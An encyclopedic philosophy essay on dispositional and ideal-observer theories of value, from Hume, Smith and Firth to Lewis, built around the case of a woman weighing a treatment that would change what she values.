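# Dispositional theories of value, the ideal observer, and whether an agent would approve of being changed

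## Defining value by approval, and the problem of a changed judge

In metaethics, the study of what evaluative judgements mean and what, if anything, makes them true, a dispositional theory holds that something is a value if and only if certain judges would be disposed, under specified conditions, to value it. Philosophers have proposed different judges: an imaginary observer with no stake in the matter, ordinary people who vividly imagine the thing they are judging, people who reason well, or the agent herself with better information. The choice of judge matters a good deal when the judge is evaluating a change in herself. A drug, a course of therapy or a persuasive friend can alter what a person cares about, and she may then approve of the change, perhaps only because she has been changed.

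### Dispositions

A glass can be fragile without ever breaking, because fragility is a disposition, a fact about what the glass would do. McKitrick (1999), in *The Metaphysics of Dispositions*, separates the disposition (fragility) from its manifestation (shattering) and from the circumstance that triggers the manifestation (striking). The simplest analysis joins the three in a conditional: an object is disposed to do M in circumstances C if and only if it would do M if C came about.

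That analysis is probably too simple. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dispositions* (2006) collects the standard counterexamples, including a glass in thick packing material. The glass would not break if someone struck it, but most people would still call it fragile. Some philosophers instead accept that the glass, while packed, has no disposition to break when struck. Similarly, someone may be disposed to value her friends yet feel nothing for them during a week of fever. So a theory that defines value by a response has to specify the circumstances in which the response counts.

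### The formula and its five open places

The general formula is this:

*X is a value if and only if certain judges would, under ideal conditions, value X.*

"Valuing" stands for whatever favourable attitude the theory uses, and "ideal conditions" for the circumstances in which the judge's response counts. The formula is a schema, and each theory must supply the details. *Dispositional theories of value* (Lewis 1999, first published in 1989) lists five questions that any version must answer.

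1. Which attitude is valuing? It could be a desire, a feeling such as admiration, a judgement, or a desire about one's own desires.
2. What category of thing can be a value? A theory of right action needs acts. A theory of value in general needs something broader, such as states of affairs or ways of living.
3. Which conditions are ideal? Full information, calm and vivid imagination are all candidates, and they need not go together. Someone who vividly imagines a surgical operation may be a good deal less calm for it.
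4. Who are the judges, or, in Lewis's wording, who are "we"? If the theory requires everyone to respond alike, a single stubborn dissenter may leave nothing that counts as a value. If it settles for fewer people, it may end up with values for you and values for me, and no common subject to disagree about.
5. How necessary is the equivalence? It might be true by definition, or true in every possible situation, or true only given the dispositions people actually have. On this depends what one should say about imaginary people who are disposed to value different things.

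Colour is the usual model for such a formula. Mark Johnston coined the term "response-dependent" in 1989 for concepts that we explain by how certain subjects would respond, and Pettit (2005), in *Response-Dependence Theories*, illustrates it with "red". A thing is red if and only if it would look red under normal conditions, and anyone who has the concept can know this without an experiment. Pettit adds that we must be able to specify the conditions independently. If "normal conditions" only meant "whatever conditions make red things look red", the formula would be true but explain nothing.

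The conditions for judging colour can be specified without presupposing which things are red. In Crispin Wright's account, set out in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Primary and Secondary Qualities*, the observer must be attentive, have normal eyesight, and look at a fairly still and nearby surface in the light of a cloudy summer noon. Wright then tries to specify conditions for a moral judgement, that some remark of Jones's was culpably insensitive. The judge must examine Jones's motives and the foreseeable consequences, make no mistake of fact or logic, and pay full attention. She must also be morally suitable, with the right principles or sentiments, since a careful and well-informed brute might see nothing wrong with the remark. But this last condition relies on the moral facts that the judge's response was supposed to settle. Wright concluded that the comparison between morals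 and colours is a mistake. A defender of the formula must either find conditions with no moral content that still produce a judge worth heeding, or accept the circularity and argue that it does no harm.

### Two directions of reading

An "if and only if" statement doesn't specify which side explains the other. The classic treatment of this problem is in Plato's *Euthyphro*, where Socrates asks Euthyphro what piety is. Euthyphro answers that the pious is what is dear to the gods. Socrates points out that the gods quarrel, so the same act might please Zeus and displease Cronos, which would make it both pious and impious. They revise the definition so that the pious is what all the gods love. This revision concerns who the judges are, which is Lewis's fourth question. Socrates then asks whether the gods love the pious because it is pious, or whether it is pious because they love it.

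On the first reading, the gods reliably, perhaps infallibly, detect holiness that is there before they respond to it. On the second, their love makes the thing holy. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy attributes the first view to Socrates and the second to Euthyphro, although in Plato's text Euthyphro agrees almost at once that the gods love holy things because they are holy. That concession refutes his definition. A thing is dear to the gods only because they love it, so their reason for loving it can be that it is holy, but not that it is dear to them. Holiness and being dear to the gods must therefore be different properties, even if exactly the same things have both.

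Dispositional theories in the full sense take the second direction, and their defenders have a reply that Euthyphro did not try. A judge values a hospital because it heals people, not because she first notices a further feature, its goodness. The hospital's goodness can then consist in its tendency to draw her response, while she still has ordinary reasons for that response. T. M. Scanlon defends the related thought that goodness supplies no reasons of its own, and that the reasons come from the other properties that make a thing good. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Fitting Attitude Theories of Value* discusses this view. However, the reply seems equally available to similar theories of every kind, and it does not resolve the worry about judges who respond warmly to the wrong features.

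Because of that worry, some philosophers have taken positions between the two readings. Pettit prefers to let "red" name a physical property of surfaces, while our colour experience explains only why the word came to name that property rather than another. Things then look red because they are red, and the equivalence still holds. Fitting attitude theories instead replace "would" with "ought to". For example, a plain dispositional view defines the funny as whatever amuses normal people in standard conditions, while a fitting attitude view defines it as what merits amusement, so a whole roomful of normal people may be wrong to laugh.

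### Why anyone would want the second direction

Dispositional theories of value are attractive because they aim to combine three views that are hard to hold together. Cognitivism is the view that moral judgements express beliefs, and so can be true or false. Naturalism, as used here, is the view that value requires nothing in the world beyond what we have reason to believe in anyway. Internalism is the view that judging something good has a conceptual connection with being motivated to pursue it. Lewis explicitly calls his own theory naturalist and internalist, and he denies that whatever we think about value is automatically true.

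Michael Smith's opening paper for *Dispositional Theories of Value*, the 1989 symposium by Smith, Lewis and Johnston, shows why the aims conflict. Suppose that the judgement "it is right to help" expresses a belief, and that anyone who makes it has some motive to help. Motives require desires, so anyone with that belief must also have a certain desire. But on the view of the mind that Smith takes from Hume, beliefs and desires are separate, and a person could have any belief without any particular desire. Apparently, either one of the two suppositions or the Humean view has to be given up.

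The dispositional theorist tries to keep them all. On this view, to believe that helping is right is to believe that one would desire to help under suitable conditions, so the belief is about desire. It can be true or false because there are facts about what people would desire. Those facts belong to psychology, so the belief can be true without a separate realm of values.

Smith's argument for the link to motive starts from deliberation. People judge options desirable in order to act on the judgement, and it is hard to see what further thought could move someone who concluded "yes, this is desirable, but so what?" Philippa Foot used etiquette as a counterexample to the moral version of this claim. A person can know that a letter written in the third person requires a reply in the third person, not care, and still be rational. Foot asked why morality should be different, and Smith concedes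 that this is a considerable challenge. He also allows that the link can fail in people who are exhausted or in despair, so he claims that someone who judges an act right either has a motive to do it or is to that extent irrational.

A smoker can believe that she would want to quit if she were fully informed and still light another cigarette, because she may not yet have that desire. Nolan (2021) argues in *What Would Lewis Do?* that tying value to attitudes helps to explain why people pursue what they judge valuable, but does not yet explain why they keep to moral constraints that are not a matter of pursuing values, such as a ban on stealing for a good cause. A theory on which moral beliefs can be true also does not guarantee that any of them are. Smith accepts that his analysis of the concept of rightness could be correct even if no act is in fact right.

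### Ana's treatment

Ana is anxious, and careful with her family's savings. She sets money aside for bad years and turns down risks her friends would take. A treatment would make her calm, but it would also make her value security less. She would still understand what the savings are for, but having them would matter less to her. Afterwards she would be glad she had taken the treatment.

If value is defined by approval, we need to know whose approval counts. Ana's treatment is a modification, which means any change to an agent's desires or values, by whatever means. Her earlier self is Ana before the treatment and her later self is Ana after it, without implying that they are two people. Her earlier self, as she is, may or may not favour the treatment (prior approval). She might favour it if she had full information and reasoned without error but kept her present values (informed prior approval).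 Her later self would certainly favour it (later approval). An impartial observer would also have a view, and her family might too, since the savings are theirs.

None of these judges is obviously the right one. Ana's later approval comes from someone the treatment has made easier to please on this point. Her earlier approval or refusal may come from the anxiety she wants to be rid of.

Ana approves of having money in reserve, which is an attitude to money and to her family's safety. That attitude doesn't determine whether she approves of coming to care less about having a reserve. Smith, for example, dislikes it when people constantly grin, but he hardly cares whether he goes on disliking it, and he would readily consider losing the distaste if someone gave him a method and a motive. By contrast, most people who care about justice would be alarmed at the prospect of ceasing to care, even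 if they knew they would feel fine afterwards.

Smith explains the difference using love of one's city. A citizen of Leningrad loves Leningrad because she grew up there, and she does not think a Berliner is mistaken to love Berlin. People who care about justice, in contrast, think it merits their concern, and that someone who stopped caring would be making a mistake. Ana's regard for security could be of either sort, and quite possibly she has never had to decide which. If it resembles the distaste for grinning, she can give it up for calm without much regret. If she thinks her family's safety merits her care, then before the change she will see her later gladness as a symptom of the damage.

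The case is especially awkward for a dispositional theory because the treatment changes the dispositions that the formula uses to define value. If what is good for Ana depends on what she is disposed to value at the time, then security matters less to her good once the treatment has worked, and she has lost only a concern that no longer had much point. If her dispositions before the treatment set the standard instead, then the treatment has left her less able to recognise something good. The facts about Ana are the same in both descriptions, and the formula doesn't determine which is correct until someone specifies whether the judge is Ana as she is at the time or as she was before the treatment.

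### Where these theories come from

The idea is older than its name. In the eighteenth century, David Hume explained moral judgement by the approval people feel when they set aside their own position and consider a character from a general point of view, and Adam Smith appealed to the sentiments of an imagined impartial spectator. Roderick Firth's "Ethical Absolutism and the Ideal Observer" (1952) gave the idea its modern analytic form, in which an ideal observer's reactions determine what is right. Kawall's *Moral Response-Dependence, Ideal Observers, and the Motive of Duty* (2004) groups such theories with divine command theories and with the dispositional theories of Mark Johnston and John McDowell, because all of them characterise morality by the reactions of certain individuals. Michael Smith, David Lewis and Johnston contributed to the 1989 symposium on the subject. They reported that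 they had discussed it so much that they could no longer always tell who had first had which idea, and they still did not fully agree.

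## The ideal observer as an impartial judge

Ana is anxious when she judges her treatment beforehand, and by the time she judges it afterwards, the treatment has changed her. One remedy is to consult a judge who is unaffected by the treatment and has no stake in the result. Adam Smith described such a judge in detail in *The Theory of Moral Sentiments* (1759). His impartial spectator is an imagined person, and Smith devotes much of his effort to explaining how ordinary people come to imagine him.

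### Smith's impartial spectator

Smith starts with sympathy, by which he means roughly what we now call empathy. A spectator imagines herself in another person's situation, notices what she would feel there, and compares that with what the other person actually feels. She approves of the feeling if the two match and disapproves if they don't. *Moral Agent and Impartial Spectator* (Harman 1986) gives the example of a man who is very upset about a minor scratch on his knee. We can understand how upset he is without sympathising, because we would not be so upset in his place. Smith thought that Hume had wrongly taken knowledge of another person's feelings to be enough for sympathy.

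People like to receive sympathy, but others can only imagine their pain, and imagined pain is usually weaker than real pain. A man who shouts for an hour about a stubbed toe will get little sympathy, so he restrains himself to a level at which others can sympathize. To do that, he has to picture how he looks to them. In *A Defense of Modest Ideal Observer Theory*, Ben-Moshe describes how people who live together constantly judge one another, and how each of them learns to see her own conduct as others see it. Her feelings then seem less urgent to her, because she sees them in the weaker form in which other people share them. With practice, she becomes more impartial about herself.

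At this stage she may only want approval, and the people around her can be poor judges. Some don't know what she did, and others gain or lose by it. Smith therefore adds a second desire, to deserve praise. Someone with this desire can't be satisfied with compliments from people who have misunderstood her, so she imagines what a fair and well-informed bystander would think. From his position her own interests count for no more than anyone else's, and she sees that she is, in Smith's phrase, "but one of the multitude". Smith also calls this bystander conscience.

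Harman once objected that a person who acts to please spectators, even imaginary ones, is too "outer directed" to be acting morally, but he gave up the objection after reading Smith. Smith writes that when he examines his own conduct he divides himself into two persons, one who judges and one who is judged. Harman points out that both are the same man, so the approval and disapproval he feels when he looks at his conduct impartially are his own, and they can change what he wants. In this way, a child who at first restrains herself to win her parents' sympathy can develop a real aversion to cheating. This explains how someone could come to share the spectator's concerns, but it does not guarantee that everyone will.

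Smith's spectator asks how she would react in the agent's place, but she has spent her life adjusting her reactions to suit other people. Harman concludes that Smith's theory makes convention more important than Hume's does. This is a drawback, because a spectator who learned her responses from a cruel society might well find its cruelties proper.

### Hume's general point of view

In 1751, eight years before Smith's book appeared, Hume defined virtue as "whatever mental action or quality gives to a spectator the pleasing sentiment of approbation". His difficulty was that approbation depends on sympathy, and we sympathise more with people close to us. A master may feel more warmly towards his faithful servant than towards Marcus Brutus, whom he knows only from history books. If we reported such feelings without correcting them, we would contradict one another, and contradict ourselves whenever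 our circumstances changed.

Hume's solution was that we judge character from a common point of view. He compared this with eyesight, where things look smaller as they recede but we don't say that they have shrunk. Similarly, we correct for our distance from the person we are judging. According to *On Why Hume's “General Point of View” Isn't Ideal–and Shouldn't Be* (Sayre-McCord, 1994), we do this by sympathising with the person and those connected with him, whom Hume calls his "narrow circle". For a statesman, the circle may include a whole country. We also judge a character by the effects it tends to have, rather than those it happens to have. For example, we think no less of a man's kindness when he loses his fortune and can no longer help anyone.

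Philosophers disagree about whether this is an ideal observer theory. Sayre-McCord thinks John Rawls and Roderick Firth, among others, are mistaken to read Hume that way. An ideal observer would respond to every effect of a person's character on everyone, whereas Hume tells us to ignore most of those effects. Kawall (2006), in *On the Moral Epistemology of Ideal Observer Theories*, considers the label controversial for both Hume and Smith but calls them at least clear precursors. Ben-Moshe calls both men's theories "modest" ideal observer theories, because their spectators set a standard that goes beyond any individual's viewpoint but stays within the human one.

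This dispute is partly about words, since it depends on how much a judge must know before we call him ideal, but there is also a real difference. Suppose a generous gift ruins the person who receives it, through accidents nobody could have foreseen. From Hume's point of view the giver's generosity is as admirable as ever, but an observer who knows everything will take the ruin into account when judging the gift.

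### Firth's analysis

Smith and Hume mainly wanted to explain how people arrive at moral judgements, whereas Firth, in *Ethical Absolutism and the Ideal Observer*, wanted to say what the judgements mean. On his analysis, to call X right, or to apply any other ethical term to it, is to say that "any ideal observer would react to X in such and such a way" under certain conditions. Different ethical terms correspond to different reactions. The analysis doesn't require anyone to believe that an ideal observer exists, because it is about how one would react, just as calling a glass fragile is a claim about how easily it would break.

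Firth looked for the ideal observer's traits in the way we already correct our moral judgements. We discount a man's opinion of a quarrel if he has the facts wrong, or if one of the parties is his brother. No correction of this kind could apply to an ideal observer. Campbell (2018), in *The Benevolent Ideal Observer Theory*, lists the resulting traits: the observer is omniscient, omnipercipient, disinterested, dispassionate, consistent and otherwise human.

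The observer is omniscient in that she knows all the non-ethical facts. She needs all of them, and not only the relevant ones, because deciding which facts are relevant to whether an act is right is often a moral decision. She is also omnipercipient, meaning that she imagines everything she knows, including how it feels to each person involved. A creditor may know that his letters frighten a family and still give their fear no weight, because he never imagines it.

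The next two traits exclude bias. A disinterested observer has no interest in particular people or things as such. She may want less suffering in the world, but she doesn't want her own sister spared at a stranger's expense. A dispassionate observer is free of emotions directed at particular people, such as jealousy or personal hatred. Someone can have one trait without the other, as when a juror has nothing to gain from a trial but hates the defendant.

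Consistency means that the observer reacts to the same act in the same way whenever she considers it, so that her verdict doesn't depend on her mood or on the case she heard before. In all other respects she is a normal human being. The analysis depends on this last requirement, because knowledge and freedom from bias remove sources of error but don't ensure that she will react to anything. To approve of some things and disapprove of others, she needs something like ordinary human feeling.

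Firth considered making the ideal observer loving and compassionate as well, but decided against it because he was not inclined to think that these virtues in themselves make someone a better moral judge. He thought they contribute knowledge of other people and disinterestedness, which the observer already has. Some philosophers have nevertheless taken the observer to be benevolent, and Campbell gives R. M. Hare as an example. Campbell himself prefers an observer defined by information, rationality and an impartial care for the welfare of conscious creatures, and he accepts that this leads to a form of utilitarianism. An earlier version of the idea appears in the work of Francis Hutcheson, Smith's teacher, who held that spectators approve out of benevolence and concluded that the best action is the one that produces the most happiness.

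It seems doubtful that knowledge and disinterestedness can replace compassion. Someone who enjoyed suffering, regardless of whose it was, would be disinterested in Firth's sense, and a vivid imagination would only add to his enjoyment. Firth can exclude him because he isn't normal. But if "normal" means typical, the standard of right and wrong depends on what most people happen to be like. If it means decent, the analysis uses a moral notion to explain moral notions. Crispin Wright's well-informed brute, who saw nothing wrong with Jones's insensitive remark, poses the same difficulty.

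### Circularity and absolutism

Firth took other precautions against circularity. If the observer knew the ethical facts, the analysis would reduce to the claim that an act is right when someone who knows which acts are right approves of it. Taliaferro (2005), in *Ideal Observer Theories of Ethics*, gives this as the reason for restricting the observer's knowledge to non-moral facts, which a person can know without knowing the moral status of anything. The observer's reaction must also be a feeling or some other attitude that we can identify without mentioning rightness, because if it were the belief that the act is right, the definition of "right" would contain the word "right".

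Critics have replied that impartiality is already a moral ideal, and that the theory therefore assumes what it should explain. Taliaferro answers by pointing out that other critics doubt whether impartiality is morally desirable at all. If philosophers can seriously disagree about that, calling someone impartial isn't obviously moral praise. This reply counters the charge that the definition is circular, but it is less help in explaining why we should let an impartial judge decide to someone who thinks morality begins with loyalty to one's own family.

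Firth called his analysis absolutist, meaning that it isn't relativist. He counted an analysis as relativist if it essentially contains egocentric terms, such as "I" or "my", whose meaning varies with the speaker. If "the treatment is wrong" meant "I would disapprove of the treatment if I were calm and well informed", then Ana's husband, who said that it was wrong, and her sister, who said that it was not, would each be talking about their own reactions, and both could be correct. Firth's analysis has no "I" in it, so the husband and the sister are both talking about what any ideal observer would feel, and at most one of them is right. Dispositional theories often have trouble explaining genuine disagreement, and *Absolutist-Dispositional Meta-Ethics and Genuine Moral Disagreement* (2022) defends Firth's theory on the ground that it avoids this trouble by being absolutist as well as dispositional.

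Some philosophers use the ideal observer without trying to define moral words. Taliaferro describes a more moderate version, which uses the observer's position to analyse the moral point of view. On this version, inquiring whether an act is right consists of trying to be impartial, learn the non-moral facts and appreciate how everyone involved feels, whatever the word "right" means. In his early work, Richard Brandt likewise used the observer chiefly as a standard for telling correct moral judgements from incorrect ones.

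The moderate version also makes it easier to answer the objection that an ideal observer might be mistaken. It seems to make sense to say "any ideal observer would approve of this, but it is wrong", which is awkward if the two halves contradict each other by definition. Some defenders respond by identifying rightness with the approval of an actual ideal observer, God. They hold that error by this observer seems conceivable but is impossible, as some philosophers hold about water without H₂O. Taliaferro reports a simpler consideration in favour of the moderate version, which is that it would be very peculiar for someone to disapprove of an act morally while believing that she would approve of it if she were impartial, knew more of the facts and understood how the people involved felt.

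### Whether ideal observers would agree

Brandt, who later defended a theory of a person's good based on informed desire, assessed Firth's proposal in 1955 and listed seven merits, which Kawall quotes. Several concern the place of feeling in ethics. The theory explains why moral questions engage our sympathies, and it still allows moral opinions to be correct or incorrect. It also explains how two people can agree about every feature of an act and disagree about whether it was right, and why acts that we call right can have so little else in common. It accounts for why we take advice from knowledgeable, impartial and consistent people, and why we drop an old opinion once we see that self-interest was behind it.

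Brandt also compared Firth's theory with emotivism, the view that moral judgements express feelings and do not state facts. An emotivist struggles to explain what makes a consideration relevant to a moral question, rather than merely effective in changing someone's mind. On Firth's theory, a fact is relevant if it would affect an ideal observer's reaction. Firth can also explain how someone may sincerely judge an act right while feeling nothing in its favour, since she is making a claim about an ideal observer's feelings, not expressing her own.

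Brandt's main worry was that ideal observers with different histories might react differently. Suppose two observers who know all the facts about Ana's savings, picture them vividly, and have no connection with her. One grew up in a household that lost everything in a bad year, and the other in one that saved for disasters that never came. They may still disagree about how much calm is worth giving up for security. None of Firth's six traits clearly rules this out, since people with either upbringing can be normal.

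Firth replied to Brandt in the same volume of the journal, and Brandt answered with further comments. On Firth's analysis, if one ideal observer approved of the treatment and another disapproved, the treatment would be neither right nor wrong, because it would be false that every ideal observer would approve of it and false that every ideal observer would disapprove. The theory would still be absolutist, because its formula would contain no "I", but it would be much less informative about hard cases.

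A defender can try to show that the split would not occur. An omnipercipient observer can imagine having had the other's childhood as vividly as her own, and perhaps the two would converge once each had done so. This is plausible where the disagreement comes from a failure of imagination, but less so where each understands the other completely and they weigh the same things differently.

Thomas Carson's version of the ideal observer theory, published in 1984, allows ideal observers to disagree. He argued that if they would all have the same attitude on some moral issues but not on others, the result is a view between extreme objectivism and extreme relativism. Charles Taliaferro replied in 1988 that there is no reason to suppose that ideal observers would disagree. We can't settle this by experiment. The nearest evidence comes from well-informed people with nothing at stake, who mostly agree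 about torture but still disagree about how to weigh prudence against peace of mind. Remaining ignorance could explain their disagreement, but Carson's position seems safer because it doesn't depend on an agreement that nobody has observed.

### Whether anyone could know the verdict

Even if all ideal observers agreed, we might be unable to find out what they agreed on. Sayre-McCord raises this problem on Hume's behalf, as a reason to prefer the general point of view. We lack the knowledge and the psychological equipment to occupy an ideal observer's position, and he thinks we can't even anticipate her reactions. People who disagree about the effects of a man's character will disagree in the same way about what an observer who knew those effects would feel. She therefore can't provide the common standard Hume was looking for, which people could use to settle their differences. Donna Haraway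 made a similar complaint when she called such a perspective "the god-trick of seeing everything from nowhere", and Firth himself had written that any plausible description of an ideal observer would be "a partial description of God".

Kawall replies that we need only predict the observer's reactions, which we can do without sharing her position, just as we can predict what a bat will do without having echolocation. We don't need to be certain either. If our predictions are reliably correct, they count as knowledge on many respectable theories of knowledge, as they do in other subjects. He adds that Firth's theory is about what makes an act right, and that Firth never told anyone to imagine being an ideal observer when making a decision. People may find out which acts are right by any method that works, such as talking to someone who can see their prejudices.

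Kawall sees no reason to believe that an omniscient observer's view of, say, a white lie would depend on facts we would never think of, such as the weather on a distant planet. He cites people of outstanding moral character as evidence. Dorothy Day, who co-founded the Catholic Worker movement and opened a house for homeless people in New York in 1933, knew a great deal about poverty and paid no attention to unrelated facts such as the movements of distant comets. Kawall expects a better-informed observer to care about much the same things as she did.

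Facts that are plainly relevant but hidden, such as the real motives of a very good liar, are harder to deal with. Kawall accepts that we will sometimes get these cases wrong, and he distinguishes the right act from the act a person is justified in doing, given what she could have known. Someone who acts carefully on the available evidence may do the wrong thing without deserving blame. He also argues that Hume's general point of view is hardly easier to reach, since it too requires knowing people's true motives, as well as deciding how far the narrow circle extends. Two people who disagree may each be convinced that they have taken it up correctly.

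Kawall is persuasive about easy cases, but his comparison with the bat has a weakness. We can check our predictions about bats by watching them, whereas nobody has ever checked a prediction about an ideal observer. Exemplary people could help us only if we already knew they were good judges, and we choose them by the moral opinions we want to test. The problem is clearer in the specific theory Kawall favours, because its observer is virtuous as well as omniscient, and he grants that it needs an independent account of the virtues. Sayre-McCord's point about disagreement also partly survives. He concedes that the observer's inaccessibility doesn't settle the matter, because people's best estimates of her reaction might be close enough to resolve their conflicts. But where they already disagree about the facts, their estimates will probably differ too.

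Ben-Moshe is sceptical about some of Kawall's solutions and starts instead with a more modest ideal observer, Smith's spectator, whose position people can construct from their own experience of judging and being open to judgement. He thinks they do this in two stages. First, the members of a society correct their misinformation and restrain their self-interest, and arrive at a spectator who applies that society's standards fairly but may still share its prejudices. In a slaveholding society, he might count only the slaveholders when weighing the interests of "all concerned". At the second stage, people imagine a spectator who represents no society in particular, and for whom "all concerned" means everyone the act affects. Ben-Moshe finds support for this in a passage Smith added to his second edition, which describes the spectator as "the representative of mankind". Local customs can still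 vary, but only within limits that exclude such things as slavery and genocide.

This judge is easier to consult than Firth's, but it is hard to get from the first stage to the second. Ben-Moshe says that the universal spectator does not arbitrarily limit whose interests count, but a slaveholder would deny that his limit was arbitrary. Slaves do matter as much as he does, but saying so in reply assumes the moral conclusion that the spectator was supposed to deliver. It would be better to rely on sympathy itself. Slaves have feelings and a view of their own situation, and the slaveholder can imagine both if he tries, though he may not try. In *Hume’s General Point of View*, Ben-Moshe makes a similar proposal about Hume, in which several spectators construct the common viewpoint together after sympathising with different people affected by the agent's conduct.

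### An impartial verdict on Ana's treatment

Firth's observer can judge Ana's treatment without the difficulty that Ana has, because the treatment changes Ana's dispositions but not the observer's. The standard therefore stays the same throughout. The observer knows how likely a bad year is and what the savings would then be worth to each member of the family, and can imagine both Ana's anxious evenings and the calm that would replace them. The observer considers Ana's later gladness along with these other facts and doesn't treat it as decisive.

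Kawall notes, following Cynthia Stark, that an impartial observer could still approve of people who favour those they love. She might well think it right for Ana to put her own family's safety first, and disapprove of a treatment that weakened Ana's wish to do so.

Smith's spectator would find the case harder. He judges a feeling by imagining himself in the situation of the person who has it, and here he can imagine being Ana before the treatment, when the savings matter a great deal, or afterwards, when they matter less. To decide between them, he needs to know how much concern for money is proper. Smith thought this varied by place. He wrote that a degree of frugality considered excessive in a Polish nobleman would be considered extravagance in a citizen of Amsterdam. A spectator with Amsterdam's standards might therefore see the treatment as the loss of a virtue, while one with the Polish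 nobility's standards might see it as a cure. Ben-Moshe's universal spectator would allow either attitude, since neither is remotely comparable to slavery or genocide.

Suppose, however, that every impartial judge would approve of the treatment, and that Ana knows it. If Taliaferro's observation is sound, it would be very strange for her to still think the treatment morally wrong. But she might still not want it. She may never have thought it wrong, and may object only because she cares about her family's security and doesn't want to care less. On Harman's reading of Smith, she could come to share the judges' approval by looking at her own case impartially until their concerns became hers. If she doesn't do that, she can accept that taking the treatment would be right without approving of it herself beforehand.

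## Lewis on values as what we would desire to desire

Ana can accept that an impartial observer would approve of her treatment and still not want it, because the observer's approval is not her own. David Lewis's theory narrows this gap by making the judges ordinary people who keep their own attachments and only have to imagine what they are judging as fully as they can. According to Lewis, something is a value if and only if we would be disposed to desire to desire it, given the fullest imaginative acquaintance with it that people can have.

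### Why valuing is a desire about a desire

Lewis wants valuing to be an attitude that is favourable by its nature. A feeling doesn't guarantee a favourable attitude, because we can imagine people who get a warm glow at the thought of honesty but are indifferent to it, or even avoid it.

Treating the favourable attitude as a belief would make the definition circular, a problem Firth also had to avoid. Lewis also had an independent argument against it. In *Desire as belief* (1988), he defends the view he takes from Hume, that we are moved entirely by desire and use our beliefs to work out how to satisfy it. His opponent holds that some beliefs, such as the belief that an act is good, can motivate us as desires do. Lewis answers, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *David Lewis*, that beliefs and desires change in different ways when we learn something, so the two can't keep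 matching.

Suppose, for example, that the strength of Ana's desire to keep her savings always equals her confidence that keeping them is good. Her desire depends on how good she expects things to be if she keeps them, so merely learning that she will keep them should not change her desire, and therefore should not change her confidence either. Now suppose she is 50 per cent confident that she will keep them and 50 per cent confident that keeping them is good, and that she treats the two claims as unrelated. The four combinations of true and false each have a probability of 1/4. A reliable friend then tells her that at least one of the claims is true. This rules out the combination in which both are false, so the other three each have a probability of 1/3, and her confidence that keeping the savings is good rises to 2/3. If she then learns that she will keep them, that confidence falls to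 1/2, although her desire should not change. The argument assumes that learning we will get something leaves our desire for it unchanged, which some philosophers reject.

Plain desire comes closer to valuing, but we desire some things that we don't value. Lewis's example is a thoughtful drug addict who craves his euphoric daze and hates himself for craving it, even apart from its costs and risks. He would like to lose the craving and to desire an ordinary, clear head, which at present he doesn't desire at all. It seems natural to say that he values the clear head and not the daze. Lewis concludes that to value something is to desire to desire it. Someone whose desires were exactly as she wished might never notice the difference between desiring and valuing.

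The idea comes from Harry Frankfurt, who used desires about desires to explain what makes a desire a person's own. As *Desires and Beliefs* (2014) presents his account, the person must want the desire to actually lead her to act, and she must be satisfied with wanting this, meaning that she has no higher-order aversion to it. Lewis's definition requires only that she desire to have the desire. Frankfurt also described a willing addict, who is glad to have his craving. Scanlon explains that this addict acts freely when he takes the drug but lacks free will in Frankfurt's sense, because the desire he acts on only happens to be one he wants to act on. By Lewis's definition, the willing addict values the drug. His valuing it doesn't make it a value, because he might stop wanting to want it if he were fully acquainted with it and with the alternative.

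There is a good reason for an account of valuing to stop at the second level of desire, the desire to desire. Suppose Tom is bored by opera but wishes he wanted to hear it. His brother Ben has no such wish, but wishes he did. Most people would say that Ben would like to value opera but doesn't. If valuing were a desire to desire to desire, we would have to say that Ben already values it.

The authority this gives to second-order desires is still somewhat arbitrary, because they are only desires, and a person can acquire one from a bullying parent or an advertisement. Scanlon notes that Frankfurt's later articles raise a similar question about the higher-order attitudes themselves. Lewis can answer this without adding further levels of desire, because he counts only the second-order desires we would have in ideal conditions.

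### What can be valued

Since valuing is a kind of desiring, we can value whatever we can desire. Lewis thought that every desire is at bottom a desire about oneself (a "de se" desire), either to have some property or to live in a certain kind of world. Values can therefore be de se too. Ana and her neighbour may both desire that Ana's children are looked after, but each may also desire to look after her own children. In the second case they want the same thing in one sense, but different children benefit, and in a famine the two mothers might compete for the same loaf.

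Firth's disinterested observer could not have a desire of this second kind, but Lewis had no objection to it. "Of course our moral aims are egocentric", he wrote in 1986, in a passage Nolan quotes. Nolan explains that Lewis meant "egocentric" broadly, to cover concern for one's family, country or even planet. Lewis thought an ethics that gave no special place to such concerns would betray our particular affections.

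Nolan uses this to address the difficulty about moral constraints. If loyalty were valuable only in the sense that the world should contain as much of it as possible, Ana ought to betray her friends whenever this would make enough strangers loyal to theirs. In two 1991 letters to the philosopher Philip Pettit, Lewis distinguished promoting a value, or trying to spread it, from pursuing a value, or trying to have it oneself. Someone who values *that I am loyal to my friends* has a reason not to betray them even if the betrayal would increase the total amount of loyalty. Lewis treated keeping one's hands clean as another value to pursue or promote. Nolan cautiously reads Lewis as thinking that we should bring about what is valuable after all, so long as this includes values that differ from person to person.

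The distinction matters for Ana's treatment. If she values only her family's security, she could let her husband take over the savings and lose nothing she values. But if she values looking after her family herself, the treatment may take away something she values even if the money is as safe as before.

### Imaginative acquaintance

Lewis thinks that if someone has never thought about what a way of life would be like, whether he values it is weak evidence of whether it is good. Lewis's examples are living as a free spirit, without law, custom, loyalty or love, and living in a world of complete harmony where nobody ever disagrees. The person's attitude would be better evidence if he imagined in detail how things would be if he had that life and if he didn't. Lewis proposes that if this imaginative acquaintance were as full as is humanly possible, his valuing the life would be an infallible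 sign that it is good.

This gives us a method for finding out what is good. We imagine the thing as thoroughly as we can and then see whether we want to want it. Nobody can be sure of having imagined anything as fully as possible, so in practice we settle for an approximation. Lewis's own philosophy of mind raises an obstacle. He held that knowing what an experience is like consists of abilities, such as imagining and recognising it, and that people normally gain these abilities only by having the experience. Ana has spent years picturing bad harvests and unpaid bills but has had few calm evenings, so she can imagine the dangers better than the calm.

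Svavarsdóttir (2020), in *Emotional Reactions and Ascriptions of Value*, says that the standard way to identify basic value is similar: we get clear about what an object is like and see whether we respond to it with feeling and motivation. She finds this puzzling, because we also appeal to value to criticise those responses. She suggests that a defender of the dispositional theory should treat asking "is this really valuable?" as an exercise in thought and feeling, and not mainly as a way to learn a fact about our dispositions. If we wanted only the fact, we would welcome an oracle who told us the answer, but she compares this oracle to one who reveals the murderer's name to someone on the first page of a thriller.

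I think most readers would find this comparison too light for serious choices, since someone deciding about medical treatment might be very glad to have a reliable oracle.

 

Even so, if Ana only hears that she would want to want the calmer life, and does not come to want to want it, she is in much the same position as when she hears the impartial observer's verdict.

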